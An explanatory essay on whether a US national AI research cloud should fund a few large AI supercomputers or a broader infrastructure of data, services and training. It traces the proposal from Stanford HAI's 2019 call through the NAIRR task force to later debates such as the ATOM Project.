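# Large AI Supercomputers or Broader Research Infrastructure: What a National Research Cloud Should Fund

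## What a national research cloud is and how the proposal arose

A national research cloud is a publicly funded service that gives university researchers computing power, data and technical help for work on artificial intelligence (AI). Two Stanford University academics proposed one for the United States in 2019, and at the start of 2021 Congress ordered a plan for it under the name National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Neither the proposal nor the law settled whether the government should spend a fixed budget on a few very large AI machines or on a wide range of computing, data and support.

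Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), backed by the leaders of 22 universities, led the call to give academics high-end computing they could not afford. Computing researchers responded with a broader plan in *A National Discovery Cloud* (Foster, Lopresti and colleagues, 2021), which proposed shared datasets, cloud services, simulation and training for research and education generally. Others preferred to rent capacity from companies or doubted the whole idea.

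### One large job or many small ones

Most current AI systems learn from examples. *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes networks made of layers of artificial neurons, which perform mathematical operations on data and pass on the results. During training, a program feeds the network thousands or millions of examples and adjusts it until it identifies the patterns correctly. The long computation that produces a finished model is called a training run, and the processing power it uses is called compute.

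Training an AI model takes an enormous number of simple, repetitive calculations. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for drawing images, performs thousands of them at once, so most AI models run on GPUs rather than on the general-purpose processor in a laptop. A GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour, is the usual unit for pricing and granting AI computing time.

An AI supercomputer consists of thousands of GPUs and a fast network that lets them work on a single job. The network matters as much as the chips. In a large training run, each GPU handles a portion of the data or of the model, and after every step the GPUs must exchange their results before they can start the next one. If the network is slow, expensive chips are idle much of the time.

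Suppose a public machine has 4,000 GPUs, which provide 672,000 GPU-hours a week. One team could spend all those hours on a single training run, or 500 teams could each use eight GPUs for the week. The 500 teams would not need the fast network between servers, because eight GPUs fit in one server. Their work would run just as well on 500 separate servers across 50 campuses, where the single large run would not work at all.

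Running large and small jobs on the same machine also lowers its utilisation, the share of available hours in which it is doing work. Before a job that fills the machine can start, the operator has to keep chips idle while smaller jobs finish.

Researchers pay nothing for computing time on most public machines, but they have to apply for it. The hours they receive are called an allocation, and the process of deciding who gets them is also called allocation. Reviewers typically judge the scientific case and whether the project can make good use of the hours. Allocation rules matter almost as much as hardware because the managers of a 4,000-GPU machine can reserve it for a handful of very large projects or divide it among hundreds of small ones.

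By contrast, a commercial cloud is run by a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which builds data centres and rents out computing and storage over the internet. Customers pay for what they use, and can rent one GPU for an afternoon or, at a much higher price, a large connected cluster. The word "cloud" in "national research cloud" therefore does not specify how large the machines would be or who would own them.

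### What American academics already had in 2020

Academics already had some publicly funded computing resources. The National Science & Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research*, which a White House committee on AI published in November 2020, surveyed the options. It listed two Department of Energy (DOE) supercomputers at the department's national laboratories, Summit and Sierra, though Sierra served mainly the nuclear-weapons programme. It also listed Stampede2 and Frontera, which the University of Texas at Austin operated with funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of academic computer science.

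Foster and colleagues wrote that the DOE and NSF supercomputers had strong capabilities in simulation, the use of equations to model how a physical system behaves, but that only small communities had access to them.

Many universities also ran their own clusters, smaller groups of connected servers for local staff and students. A campus cluster is convenient once it exists, but someone has to buy, install and maintain it. The National Science & Technology Council, citing a 2018 NSF workshop, reported that renting from a cloud company is much faster. But grant accounting favored buying equipment. Universities commonly add overhead charges to rented services but not to large equipment, so a grant buys less cloud time than its face value suggests. The Council thought this difference was worth revisiting, although existing law prevented some agencies from changing the rates.

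Several agencies were already buying cloud time on researchers' behalf. The National Institutes of Health had partnerships with cloud companies for biomedical research, and NASA was testing commercial services for AI work by its staff and their collaborators. NSF used CloudBank, which it dates to 2020. CloudBank's staff dealt with the cloud companies, helped NSF allocate time to computer science projects, managed the accounts and trained the users. The Council regarded such pilots as evidence on whether a national research cloud was feasible. It also found that access methods varied from one cloud to another and that there were few materials to teach researchers how to use them.

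Foster and colleagues called all this an "ad hoc mix of campus computers, supercomputers, and commercial clouds". The Council's survey supports that description. The disagreement was over which part of the mix most needed public money.

### From Stanford's proposal to a federal task force

The first call for a National Research Cloud came on 22 October 2019 in Stanford HAI's *We Need a National Vision for AI*, by the institute's directors, Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy. The paper proposed at least $120 billion of government investment over ten years, with annual spending of $7 billion on research, $3 billion on education and $2 billion on support for entrepreneurs. It mentioned the National Research Cloud in part of one sentence under research, as a source of "high value data and high-performance computing", and gave it no budget of its own.

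The institute also enlisted the presidents and provosts of 22 universities to support a joint letter to the President and Congress, which argued that the cost of training was shutting universities out of advanced AI research. Accounts differ on what happened to the letter. CSIS described it as submitted, and VentureBeat reported that the universities had sent it in 2019. But Li and Etchemendy, who organised the letter and were in the best position to know, wrote on 28 March 2020 that they had decided to hold it back while university leaders dealt with the pandemic. The letter was public by April 2021, when Foster and colleagues cited the copy on Stanford's website.

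Stanford HAI's March 2020 statement, *National AI Research Resource*, first appeared under the title "National Research Cloud". In it, Li and Etchemendy asked for a government-led task force to establish a cloud that would provide affordable high-end computing, large government-held datasets in a secure environment, and the expertise to use both. They illustrated the cost problem with Google's Meena chatbot, which had taken nearly $1.5 million of computing to train. Their examples of what researchers might achieve depended at least as much on data, such as Medicare and veterans' health records or government weather observations, as on computing.

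They did not ask for a supercomputer anywhere in the post. A year later, Foster and colleagues described the backers of a research cloud as advocates of "large investments in AI supercomputers". That is a fair reading of the Meena example, since a training run of that kind needs many connected chips, but a less fair reading of the post as a whole.

In the same month, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal body that advised Congress and the President on AI and national security, took up the idea. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and its members included Andrew Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) cited the Stanford proposal as similar and used the name National AI Research Resource. The commissioners asked Congress for a task force and for $25 million to cover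 the first year of a five-year pilot. They wanted to partner with private companies to avoid the high start-up costs of a government-run data centre. They left the task force to decide whether the result should be a single cloud or a federation of several resources.

On 4 June 2020, Senator Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, introduced the National AI Research Resource Task Force Act (ProPublica, *National AI Research Resource Task Force Act of 2020*, 2020). Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, partnered with him. Representative Anna Eshoo and colleagues introduced the House version the same day (Bill Sponsor, *H. R. 7096*, 2020).

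By the end of the month more than 20 organisations had endorsed the plan. VentureBeat listed Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and the GPU maker Nvidia, along with Stanford, Ohio State University, Mozilla and the Allen Institute for AI. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics also named Microsoft in *Big tech and major research institutes back US national AI cloud initiative*, and reported that the platform would probably run on commercial clouds. This would have been a change from the traditional reliance on government laboratories and supercomputers, and would have made some of the bill's supporters likely suppliers of the platform.

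Congress included the bill in the annual defence authorisation act, which became law on 1 January 2021. The U.S. Code now defines the resource as a system that gives "researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines" access to compute. The compute must be located with publicly available, AI-ready datasets from government and other sources. The system must also include a research environment with suitable educational tools and user support.

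Most of this wording follows the recommendation NSCAI made nine months earlier. The phrase about fields and disciplines widened the commission's one-sentence description, which referred only to researchers and students. Wright (2021), in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force*, reported that computing researchers, through the Computing Community Consortium and its parent association, gave "significant input" to the people drafting the wider legislation.

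The definition leaves open whether to fund large machines or broad infrastructure. It requires data, teaching tools and support as well as compute, so a supercomputer alone would not satisfy it. But it sets no minimum for any of these and does not specify how large the machines should be. A single large GPU system with a data library and a help desk would qualify, and so would a network of modest ones.

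The Act created a task force and no computing capacity. Its 12 members were to investigate whether a national resource was feasible and advisable, and to draw up a roadmap for building and sustaining one. Congress required the roadmap to cover:

- goals and measures of success;
- ownership, governance and the allocation of resources;
- the technical capabilities required, including staff to prepare and curate data;
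- barriers to the use of government datasets;
- security, privacy and civil rights;
- long-term funding, from the government and from private partners.

Estimates of that funding varied widely. At the end of 2020 Li, in *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, put the proposal at $1 billion to $10 billion a year for ten years. In March 2021 the commission published its final report. In the research chapter, NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the commissioners asked for an initial $30 million a year, to grow with the number of users, plus private contributions. Li's lowest figure is 33 times as large. At Meena's price, $30 million would have paid for 20 training runs, with nothing left for staff or data.

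The commissioners wanted more than bigger computers, however, and did not expect the resource to do everything. They also recommended separate test facilities for AI systems, $25 million a year for a DOE programme to create and maintain datasets, and another $25 million a year for an open network of machine-readable knowledge. Together the two data programmes would have cost more than the resource itself.

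Foster and colleagues published their alternative in April 2021. They agreed that academics needed better access to AI supercomputers, but argued that American leadership required "far more than enabling big computations by a few".

The task force took shape that summer. In the White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021), dated 10 June, officials named the members, in the equal thirds that the law required:

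| Sector | Members |
|---|---|
| Government | Lynne Parker (White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, co-chair); Erwin Gianchandani (NSF, co-chair); Frederick Streitz (DOE); Elham Tabassi (National Institute of Standards and Technology) |
| Universities | Julia Lane (New York University); Fei-Fei Li (Stanford); Michael Norman (University of California, San Diego); Dan Stanzione (University of Texas at Austin) |
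| Private organisations and individuals | Daniela Braga (DefinedCrowd); Mark Dean (retired, formerly IBM and the University of Tennessee); Oren Etzioni (Allen Institute for AI); Andrew Moore (Google) |

Li had co-written the original proposal, Moore had sat on the NSCAI, and Stanzione's university ran two of the main NSF supercomputers. The members first met on 28 July, according to the White House's *Readout of the First National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Meeting* (2021). Their final report was due in November 2022.

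Five days before that meeting, the government had invited the public to comment on the roadmap. It had received 84 responses when the comment period closed on 1 October 2021. Officials collected them in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information (RFI) on an Implementation Plan* (2021). Respondents included Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, several DOE laboratories, the American Civil Liberties Union and the AI company Anthropic. The AI Now Institute and the Data & Society Research Institute, both critics of the plan, sent a joint response. The consulting firm Accenture asked the task force to make curated datasets its top priority, especially those on climate, health and the economy, and to fill gaps in the national laboratories' computing without duplicating it.

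## The case for large AI supercomputers

In its comment to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic, then in its first year, agreed that education and datasets needed money too, but wrote that "arguably none are more strategic or immediately pressing" than access to compute. Accenture gave the task force nearly the opposite advice, which was to put data first.

Supporters of that advice argue that the biggest advances in AI have come from large training runs, whose cost has risen so fast that only a few companies can pay for them. Universities therefore lose researchers to those companies, and the researchers who stay cannot reproduce the leading systems or check what their developers say about them. Because a large run needs thousands of connected chips, supporters conclude that the government should provide machines at the scale companies use rather than rely on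 many small grants.

Supporters made these points in separate documents over several years, and few held the position in a pure form.

### Advances have come from larger runs

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and approaches that relied on more computing overtook theirs.

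His first example is chess. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

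Anthropic went further than Sutton's essay, concluding from it that finding the next breakthroughs may take ever larger amounts of compute. Sutton wrote about which methods work best in the long run and did not discuss who should own the computers. He attributed those methods' success to computing getting exponentially cheaper, which could even be a reason to wait and buy more later for the same money.

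The figures CSIS quoted in its commentary on the university letter make waiting look much worse. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months and grew 300,000-fold. At the pace of Moore's Law, the long-standing trend in the number of transistors on a chip, it would have grown sevenfold. Cheaper chips therefore explain only a small part of the growth, which came mostly from developers using more chips, running them for longer and choosing chips better suited to AI. A university with a flat budget would have fallen further behind every year.

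### Only a few companies can pay

According to CSIS, the leaders of the 22 universities wrote that training a state-of-the-art system on a commercial cloud could cost tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars. In their letter, quoted by the news site ExecutiveGov, they asked the government to devote "substantially more computational, data and human resources" to AI. In the March 2020 Stanford HAI post, Li and Etchemendy wrote that most corporations, let alone academics, could not afford a bill like Meena's $1.5 million.

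Those sums soon looked small. In February 2024 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave Congress a series of estimates for frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date. His estimates, in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2024), drew on Anthropic's spending and research papers from across the industry.

| Period | Clark's estimate of the cost to train one leading model |
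|---|---|
| Before 2020 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 2020 | $1 million to $5 million |
| 2021 and 2022 | $10 million to $20 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | $50 million to $100 million |
| 2024 and 2025 (forecast) | Hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Late 2025 onwards (forecast) | Possibly $1 billion |

The House Science Committee (2023) had earlier circulated estimates showing a similar rise in cost across three OpenAI models, from $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to $4 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and more than $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

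A single university could cover the pre-2020 sums from ordinary research funding. Clark attributed the rise since then to scaling laws, research findings that let developers predict how well a model will perform from the resources used to train it. Being able to predict this made it less risky to spend more.

Clark also cited one company's plan to have 350,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip, by the end of 2024. At about $30,000 each, they would cost $10.5 billion. The $30 million a year that NSCAI wanted for the national resource would have bought 1,000 of them a year, with no money left for a building to house them.

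### What universities lose

In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2022) told a Senate committee that academics ran most large-scale AI experiments from the 1960s until 2010, and that companies have run the vast majority since. CSIS expected the shift to reinforce itself, because professors who could no longer do leading research would move to companies and the next generation of students would lose their teachers. Universities would also be less able to pursue risky long-term projects, which corporate laboratories tend to avoid.

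In 2024 Clark told the House committee that universities and the government were often losing talent already, because the clearest way to learn how to train and evaluate very large systems was to join a company. He hoped a public resource would let scientists stay longer in academia.

Universities also lose the ability to repeat companies' experiments. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020, and Clark traced who built similar models afterward. Huawei was first, in April 2021, followed by the South Korean company Naver and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. In 2022 a group linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing released GLM-130B, which Clark called the best open-source language model then available. He was showing how quickly China was advancing, but his account also supports the case for public machines, because the early replications he named came from companies and the one university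 he mentioned was Chinese.

A cheaper remedy would be for companies to let academics use their models. In 2024, Clark called this "necessary but not sufficient". Anthropic already gave some researchers free or subsidised access, mostly for work on safety. But every query costs the company money, and its staff have to spend time teaching outsiders to use the system. The company also has to choose which research to support, and Clark admitted it had no good way to tell whether it was choosing well.

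His own examples of useful outside scrutiny support his case less well, because neither required anyone to train a large model. People who tried GPT-3 discovered that it could do basic computer programming. Gender Shades, a study by outside researchers, found harmful biases in commercial facial recognition, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology then expanded its tests of such systems. In both cases, outsiders examined a system that a company had already built.

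Other questions require researchers to train a model, not just have access to a finished one. To find out whether a bias comes from the training data, for example, a researcher has to change the data, retrain the model and compare the two versions.

Company secrecy adds to the problem. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, argued in early 2024 that the top companies had already tried most of the ideas academics were working on, often at larger scale, and were publishing less about the results. If so, academics spend part of their time rediscovering what companies already know, and the public depends on those companies to understand the technology.

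### Why small machines do not add up to a large one

Engineers estimate the number of operations in a training run as about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

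Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of text, a small job by current standards, takes 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations. If one GPU does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, the job takes about 58,000 GPU-hours. A research group with one eight-GPU server would need about 300 days to finish it, while a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would need less than three days.

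Leading open models are much bigger. Many use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. The second row of the table below assumes 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens.

| Model | Operations | GPU-hours | On 8 GPUs | On 1,000 GPUs | On 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 58,000 | 304 days | 2.4 days | 6 hours |
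| 40 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 million | 36 years | 104 days | 10 days |

The largest clusters would take longer than these estimates, because each added GPU contributes a little less. Each estimate also covers only one run, and research usually takes several. Training ten versions of the smaller model, each on different data, would take more than eight years on the eight-GPU server and 24 days on the 1,000-GPU cluster.

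Splitting the same 1,000 GPUs among 125 universities, with eight at each, would make training difficult because the servers must constantly exchange results. Suppose each step of the smaller run processes 4 million tokens, so the run takes 500,000 steps. On a well-connected cluster, each step takes about 0.4 seconds. At the end of each step, every server has to share its proposed correction to each of the 7 billion parameters, which comes to 14 gigabytes per server at two bytes per correction.

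Sending 14 gigabytes over a campus connection of 10 gigabits a second takes about 11 seconds. Doing this at each of 500,000 steps would add 65 days to a three-day job, and the GPUs would be idle about 96% of the time.

Engineers can reduce the delay by letting each site work alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its results, so distance slows training but doesn't prevent it. The delay grows with the size of the model, because each additional parameter adds to the data that the sites have to exchange. A larger model may also not fit in a single server's memory, in which case the GPUs have to communicate during each step as well as after it.

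The arithmetic supports concentrating computing power in large machines, but it does not show that every academic needs a giant one. The 4,000-GPU machine imagined earlier could train the smaller model in about 15 hours, but the larger model would take up the whole machine for 26 days.

### Anthropic's two tracks

Anthropic's 2021 comment contained the most detailed plan for putting large runs into a shared public resource. The company proposed two ways to apply for support:

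- About 70% of the money would go to an open competition for researchers at any American academic institution, with expert panels like those that NSF already used.
- About 30% would go to "a handful" of very large projects, after a more demanding review. Several universities could apply together, and NSF might choose topics in advance, such as AI and climate change.

Anthropic wanted ten or fewer projects to have roughly 30% of the computing capacity in the first year. This would test whether the system could handle big experiments and set it apart from research programmes the government already funded. From the second year, a tenth of all grant money would go to researchers who had not received any before.

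Anthropic suggested several measures of success, including the number of first-time grant holders and their geographic spread. The most ambitious was whether academics could build models that matched industry's in compute and dataset size. Anthropic considered this important because researchers who can build comparable systems can also "critique and analyze" those that companies develop. It reported having several GPUs per researcher, while the academic laboratories it talked to sometimes had several researchers per GPU.

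The company suggested 100,000 A100 GPUs, the generation before the H100, for a "truly competitive" resource. It described this as an ideal that the country would probably reach only well into the future. Canada's national research computing platform had 2,610 GPUs in 2021 and could grant only 22% of the GPU capacity researchers requested.

The 30% share would not guarantee each project enough GPUs to train large models. On a 4,000-GPU machine, the share would be 1,200 GPUs, or 120 for each of ten equal projects. A team with 120 H100s could train the 7-billion-parameter model in 20 days, much faster than most academics could on their own server, but the larger model in the table would take more than two years. To match industry, the managers would need a much bigger machine or far fewer than ten projects.

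Anthropic did not ask for a new government supercomputer either. It wanted researchers to spend their grants as credits with commercial cloud companies. It also wanted a test of whether existing DOE supercomputers could do the same work. Hyperdimensional also considered renting capacity a sensible start, but argued that owning the machines would be significantly cheaper in the long run. Supporters of very large runs can disagree about whether the government should buy any hardware.

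### Fully open models and the ATOM Project

By 2025, some supporters wanted a few well-equipped teams to build leading models and give them to everyone, a more specific request than time on big machines.

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) uses "open weights" for models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code. Researchers often call these open-source models "fully open". They need the data and code to rebuild a model or trace its behaviour to a cause.

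Nathan Lambert, who helped build the fully open OLMo models, launched the ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project in August 2025 with *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published in Interconnects. He recommended that the United States maintain at least one lab devoted to training open models, with 10,000 or more leading GPUs. The project later changed "at least one lab" to "multiple labs" on its website. Its supporters include the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Christopher Manning, and the heads of Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Some of them lead organisations that would be natural candidates for the funding.

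Lambert argues that researchers everywhere build on open models, so the country that produces the best ones gains influence over what the field studies. He pointed to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a popular way to improve a model by training it on problems whose answers a computer can check. Researchers had done most of this work on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In August 2025, more than 40% of new modified language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, were based on Qwen. The share based on Meta's Llama had fallen from nearly 50% in autumn 2024 to 15%.

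He considered programmes such as NAIRR important for widening access, but "not enough to create breakthrough models". Dividing the money among many small projects would fail for the same reason, because no team would have enough compute in one place. The teams could be fairly small, since fifty to a few hundred people was standard for a top model.

Under the ATOM plan, only a few teams would use the machines, but anyone could study, modify and build on the resulting models. A graduate student with one server gains more from a strong open model than from a tiny share of a supercomputer. The plan therefore avoids a problem in the 2020 proposals, under which a few large projects would use up computing hours that hundreds of other researchers wanted.

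The call for 10,000 GPUs may seem excessive beside the widely quoted figure of $5 million for training the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, because that figure covers only the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, the 2.5 million GPU-hours for the larger model in the table would also cost $5 million. Lambert called the DeepSeek figure misleading because it leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the many experiments that come first. He wanted enough GPUs for a team to keep experimenting during its main run. In press reports that Slashdot quoted, he put the cost of access to 10,000 GPUs at $100 million or more. Buying that many H100s at the price Clark gave would cost $300 million.

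A lack of hardware is only part of the American problem, however. In November 2025 the ATOM Project added a list of American developers to its site and noted that the United States and China each had roughly 20 laboratories releasing high-quality models. Many of the American models had less impact because they were smaller and had more restrictive licences, and a company can change its licence without buying more GPUs.

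American open models had not caught up with Chinese ones by late 2026. All four models that Lambert listed as key open-weight releases of 2026 came from two Chinese developers, Zhipu and Moonshot AI. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) described Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI. In September, the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed a call by the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group, for more American investment in open models. Its main reasons were competition, lower costs and local control.

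The best-known American effort of this kind already has some public money. Ai2 (2026) reported that NSF and Nvidia had awarded it $152 million to build fully open models for science, and that the first new machines were coming into use in May.

### What supporters assume

The strongest version of the argument depends on the government being able to keep up with companies. Clark was inconsistent about how close academics needed to get to the frontier. In 2022 he expected industry to keep defining it, and wanted academics "sufficiently close to it" to analyse leading systems and test their safety. In 2024 he wanted them to work "at the same scale as industry".

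Matching industry looks unrealistic on the budgets then under discussion. According to Hyperdimensional, the task force put the full cost of the national resource at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. One $1 billion training run, which Clark thought possible from late 2025, would cost more than two years of that budget. His 2022 goal is much easier to defend. He pointed out that particle physicists already share very large machines that no single university could afford. However, those physicists do not have to outspend companies that buy bigger machines every year.

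Lambert's expectations also became more modest. In 2025 he wrote that America's leading open models "should be the best models in the world". A year later, in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026), he recommended his own essay on why open models will always trail closed ones in performance. If they do, the case for funding them depends on the weaker claim that researchers can learn enough from a model somewhat behind the frontier to justify the cost. That is plausible for studies of how training works, but less so for studies of abilities or dangers that appear only in the most capable systems.

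Supporters also assume that universities can find the people to run such machines. Anthropic employed several full-time engineers mainly to keep its cluster stable and usable, and told the task force that a successful public resource would have to do the same. Universities would compete for such engineers with the companies already hiring away their researchers.

Someone also has to choose the handful of projects. A review panel that backs five large runs can tolerate far fewer failures than one that spreads the money over 500 small grants. Lambert proposed funding several centres so that one failure would not end the whole effort, but each additional centre needs another 10,000 GPUs.

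Finally, the public benefits only if the teams share what they produce. Anthropic warned that the government might spend heavily to widen access to AI research, yet the results might stay within a small group or a single institution. It recommended that a significant portion of projects release their software or publish their findings, and left the share to the task force.

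## The case for a broader National Discovery Cloud

Foster and colleagues argued for a National Discovery Cloud partly out of concern that heavy public spending might benefit only a small group. Anthropic raised the same concern a few months later.

The Computing Community Consortium, which helps computing researchers agree on long-term goals and take them to funding agencies, released the plan on 14 April 2021, as Wright announced in *National Discovery Cloud* (2021). Its five authors were familiar with large computers. Ian Foster and Katie Schuman worked at Argonne and Oak Ridge, two DOE laboratories that run some of the world's largest supercomputers. Bill Gropp was at the University of Illinois, Daniel Lopresti at Lehigh University, and Mark Hill at both Microsoft and the University of Wisconsin.

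### Three changes in computing

Foster and colleagues built their case on three developments of the previous two decades: cloud platforms, discovery from very large datasets, and simulation.

They compared the cloud to the personal computer. In the 1960s only rich companies and government laboratories could afford a computer. Cheap PCs later let far more people write programs, and inventions such as the World Wide Web followed. With a cloud platform, a small group can now build an online service in weeks and expand it to thousands or millions of users. One of their examples was Globus, a service for moving and managing research data. A biologist can use it to send files from a DNA sequencer to a distant supercomputer without writing any transfer software.

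Using the cloud this way differs from renting chips by the hour, which is what most people in the 2020 debate had in mind. In a short restatement of the plan, Foster and colleagues warned that treating the public cloud as an "elastic computer" undersells it. They pointed to MG-RAST, a website where any scientist can upload a metagenomic dataset (DNA from all the microbes in a sample of soil or seawater) and get back a sophisticated analysis. Many of those scientists could not have done the analysis themselves, however many GPU-hours they had.

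Cheaper sensors and storage have given fields such as transport and environmental monitoring far more data than before. Machine learning can find patterns in this data that nobody could find by hand. For instance, a model trained on continuous readings from a network of weather radars can learn what usually comes before a dangerous storm.

Simulation lets engineers design aircraft without extensive flight tests, and lets chemists search for new materials and drugs in months rather than years. Foster and colleagues also expected wide use of digital twins, which are detailed simulations of a particular thing, such as a factory or a patient. A doctor could try a drug on a patient's digital twin before giving it to the patient.

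They thought the three would matter most in combination, and gave the example of a team designing energy-efficient materials. A supercomputer simulates candidate compounds, and an AI model uses the results to choose which to simulate next. The results build up into a large dataset, which other teams can search through a cloud service. A team with only the supercomputer would have to repeat simulations that others had already run.

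Parts of a broader National Discovery Cloud already exist in nanotechnology. *nanoHUB services for FAIR simulations and data* (Mejia, Clark and colleagues, 2023) describes nanoHUB, a platform where researchers, teachers and students run simulations online. Its newer tools automatically save every run and add the results to a database that all users can search.

In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery*, a set of slides for a March 2020 workshop, Foster (2020) compared the Lewis and Clark expedition of 1804 with a drive along Route 66. The explorers needed months of preparation, expert guides and 18 months to cross the continent in one direction, whereas a twentieth-century motorist needed a map and a few days. Foster wanted shared platforms to make research easier, as the highway had made travel easier.

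### Gaps and proposed remedies

Foster and colleagues wrote that few datasets were "AI-ready", meaning clean, well labelled and documented enough for a program to learn from. Anyone with a credit card could rent commercial cloud capacity, they said, but nobody was coordinating efforts to turn it into services for researchers across the country. They also said that students had too little access to learn the skills that future jobs would require. They gave no figures for any of these shortages.

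They proposed six new capabilities:

- Large reference datasets, covering subjects such as the natural world, the economy and human physiology. Grossman (2016), in *The Design of a Community Science Cloud*, described a small forerunner, the Open Science Data Cloud. It held more than a million gigabytes of scientific data, which anyone could download, and offered small amounts of free computing so that researchers could analyse the data in place.
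- A shared platform on which researchers build services for one another. The developers of the next MG-RAST could then concentrate on the biology instead of setting up their own storage and user accounts.
- New courses and curricula. A materials class could run a real simulation on nanoHUB, for example, and compare its results with those of earlier users.
- Substantial computing, storage and networks. A team training a storm-forecasting model needs all three, because it has to store years of radar readings, move them to the processors and then run the training.
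- Links to supercomputers and automated laboratories. An AI model could choose a compound, a robot could make and test it, and the model could use the result to choose the next one.
- Privacy and security from the start, with audits. A researcher studying patients from several hospitals could work on the records in a secure system that logs every use, so that none of the hospitals has to hand out copies.

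An AI supercomputer would provide part of the fourth item and could be one of the machines in the fifth, but it would do little for the other four.

Some parts of the programme would also have conflicting needs. A dataset that hundreds of teams rely on needs permanent staff and a stable format, but experimental services need freedom to change and fail. Foster and colleagues recognised this tension between persistence and innovation and left it for later planners to resolve.

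### The objection to AI supercomputers alone

The white paper's direct reply to the research cloud takes up one short paragraph. Together with the rest of the text, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. Societies that embrace cloud platforms, large datasets and simulation will lead in this century, and the others will decline.
2. Research and education are where a country gains most from these technologies, because they produce its innovations and train its workforce.
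3. American researchers and students lack access to important parts of all this.
4. AI supercomputers would provide only one of the missing parts, and only a few groups would use them for big computations.
5. Large AI supercomputers therefore cannot secure American leadership by themselves, and the government should fund a wider programme.

The third premise has the best support. Foster and colleagues named specific gaps, and the National Science & Technology Council had reported similar ones five months earlier.

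The first premise has much weaker support. The examples show that the new tools are useful, but not that a nation's success or failure depends on them. The paper asserts three times that groups with a given capability have a "large and growing competitive advantage" over those without it, but never cites a measurement to support this.

To support the second premise, they cited as a precedent the supercomputer centres that NSF set up in the 1980s, which they credited with spurring American innovation in simulation. This is an odd precedent for an argument against concentrating on big machines, because the centres were set up to provide them. At most, it shows that public computing of either kind can pay off.

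The fourth premise holds for who would run the machines, but less clearly for who would benefit, because many others can build on one team's open model, as they could under the ATOM plan.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is modest, because most supporters of a research cloud also wanted data and training, and Foster and colleagues agreed that academics needed better access to AI supercomputers. They disagreed over how to divide a limited budget. To settle that, Foster and colleagues would have had to show that another $10 million does more good spent on datasets than on GPUs. They gave no total budget, no price for any of the six capabilities, and no measure of leadership (which can mean several things) for comparing them.

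The budget is still under pressure. According to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, public investment has not kept up with the rapid growth in hardware costs and in the number of researchers who depend on such infrastructure.

### Doubts about their own plan

Foster and colleagues were frank about the risks, several of which apply to a research cloud as well.

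Computing researchers often need to change the hardware or the basic software that controls it. Commercial clouds hide those layers from customers, which makes ordinary programming easier but rules out such experiments. A provider may even have to forbid these experiments to protect other customers. A discovery cloud made up only of commercial services could therefore "stunt whole lines of computing research".

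They also worried about energy use and asked how to organise a discovery cloud to reduce the harm, but did not suggest an answer. The energy used to produce the results in a typical paper at a leading AI conference had risen sharply over several years, and total consumption would rise further if many more researchers got the same equipment and worked in the same way. A broad programme could use more energy than a narrow one because its purpose is to bring in more users.

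Privacy posed a similar problem, because giving more people access to more data creates more chances to leak or misuse it. Foster and colleagues called for basic research into the conflict between openness and security. That may be sensible in the long run, but a hospital deciding whether to share its records next year needs an answer sooner.

Finally, they thought the whole field had narrowed as researchers tried to keep up with the large companies in a few cities where much of the work was concentrated. They expected a discovery cloud to help, but said that research would also need other structural changes, which they did not specify. Cheaper access might even narrow the field further if newcomers use it to produce smaller versions of what the companies have already done.

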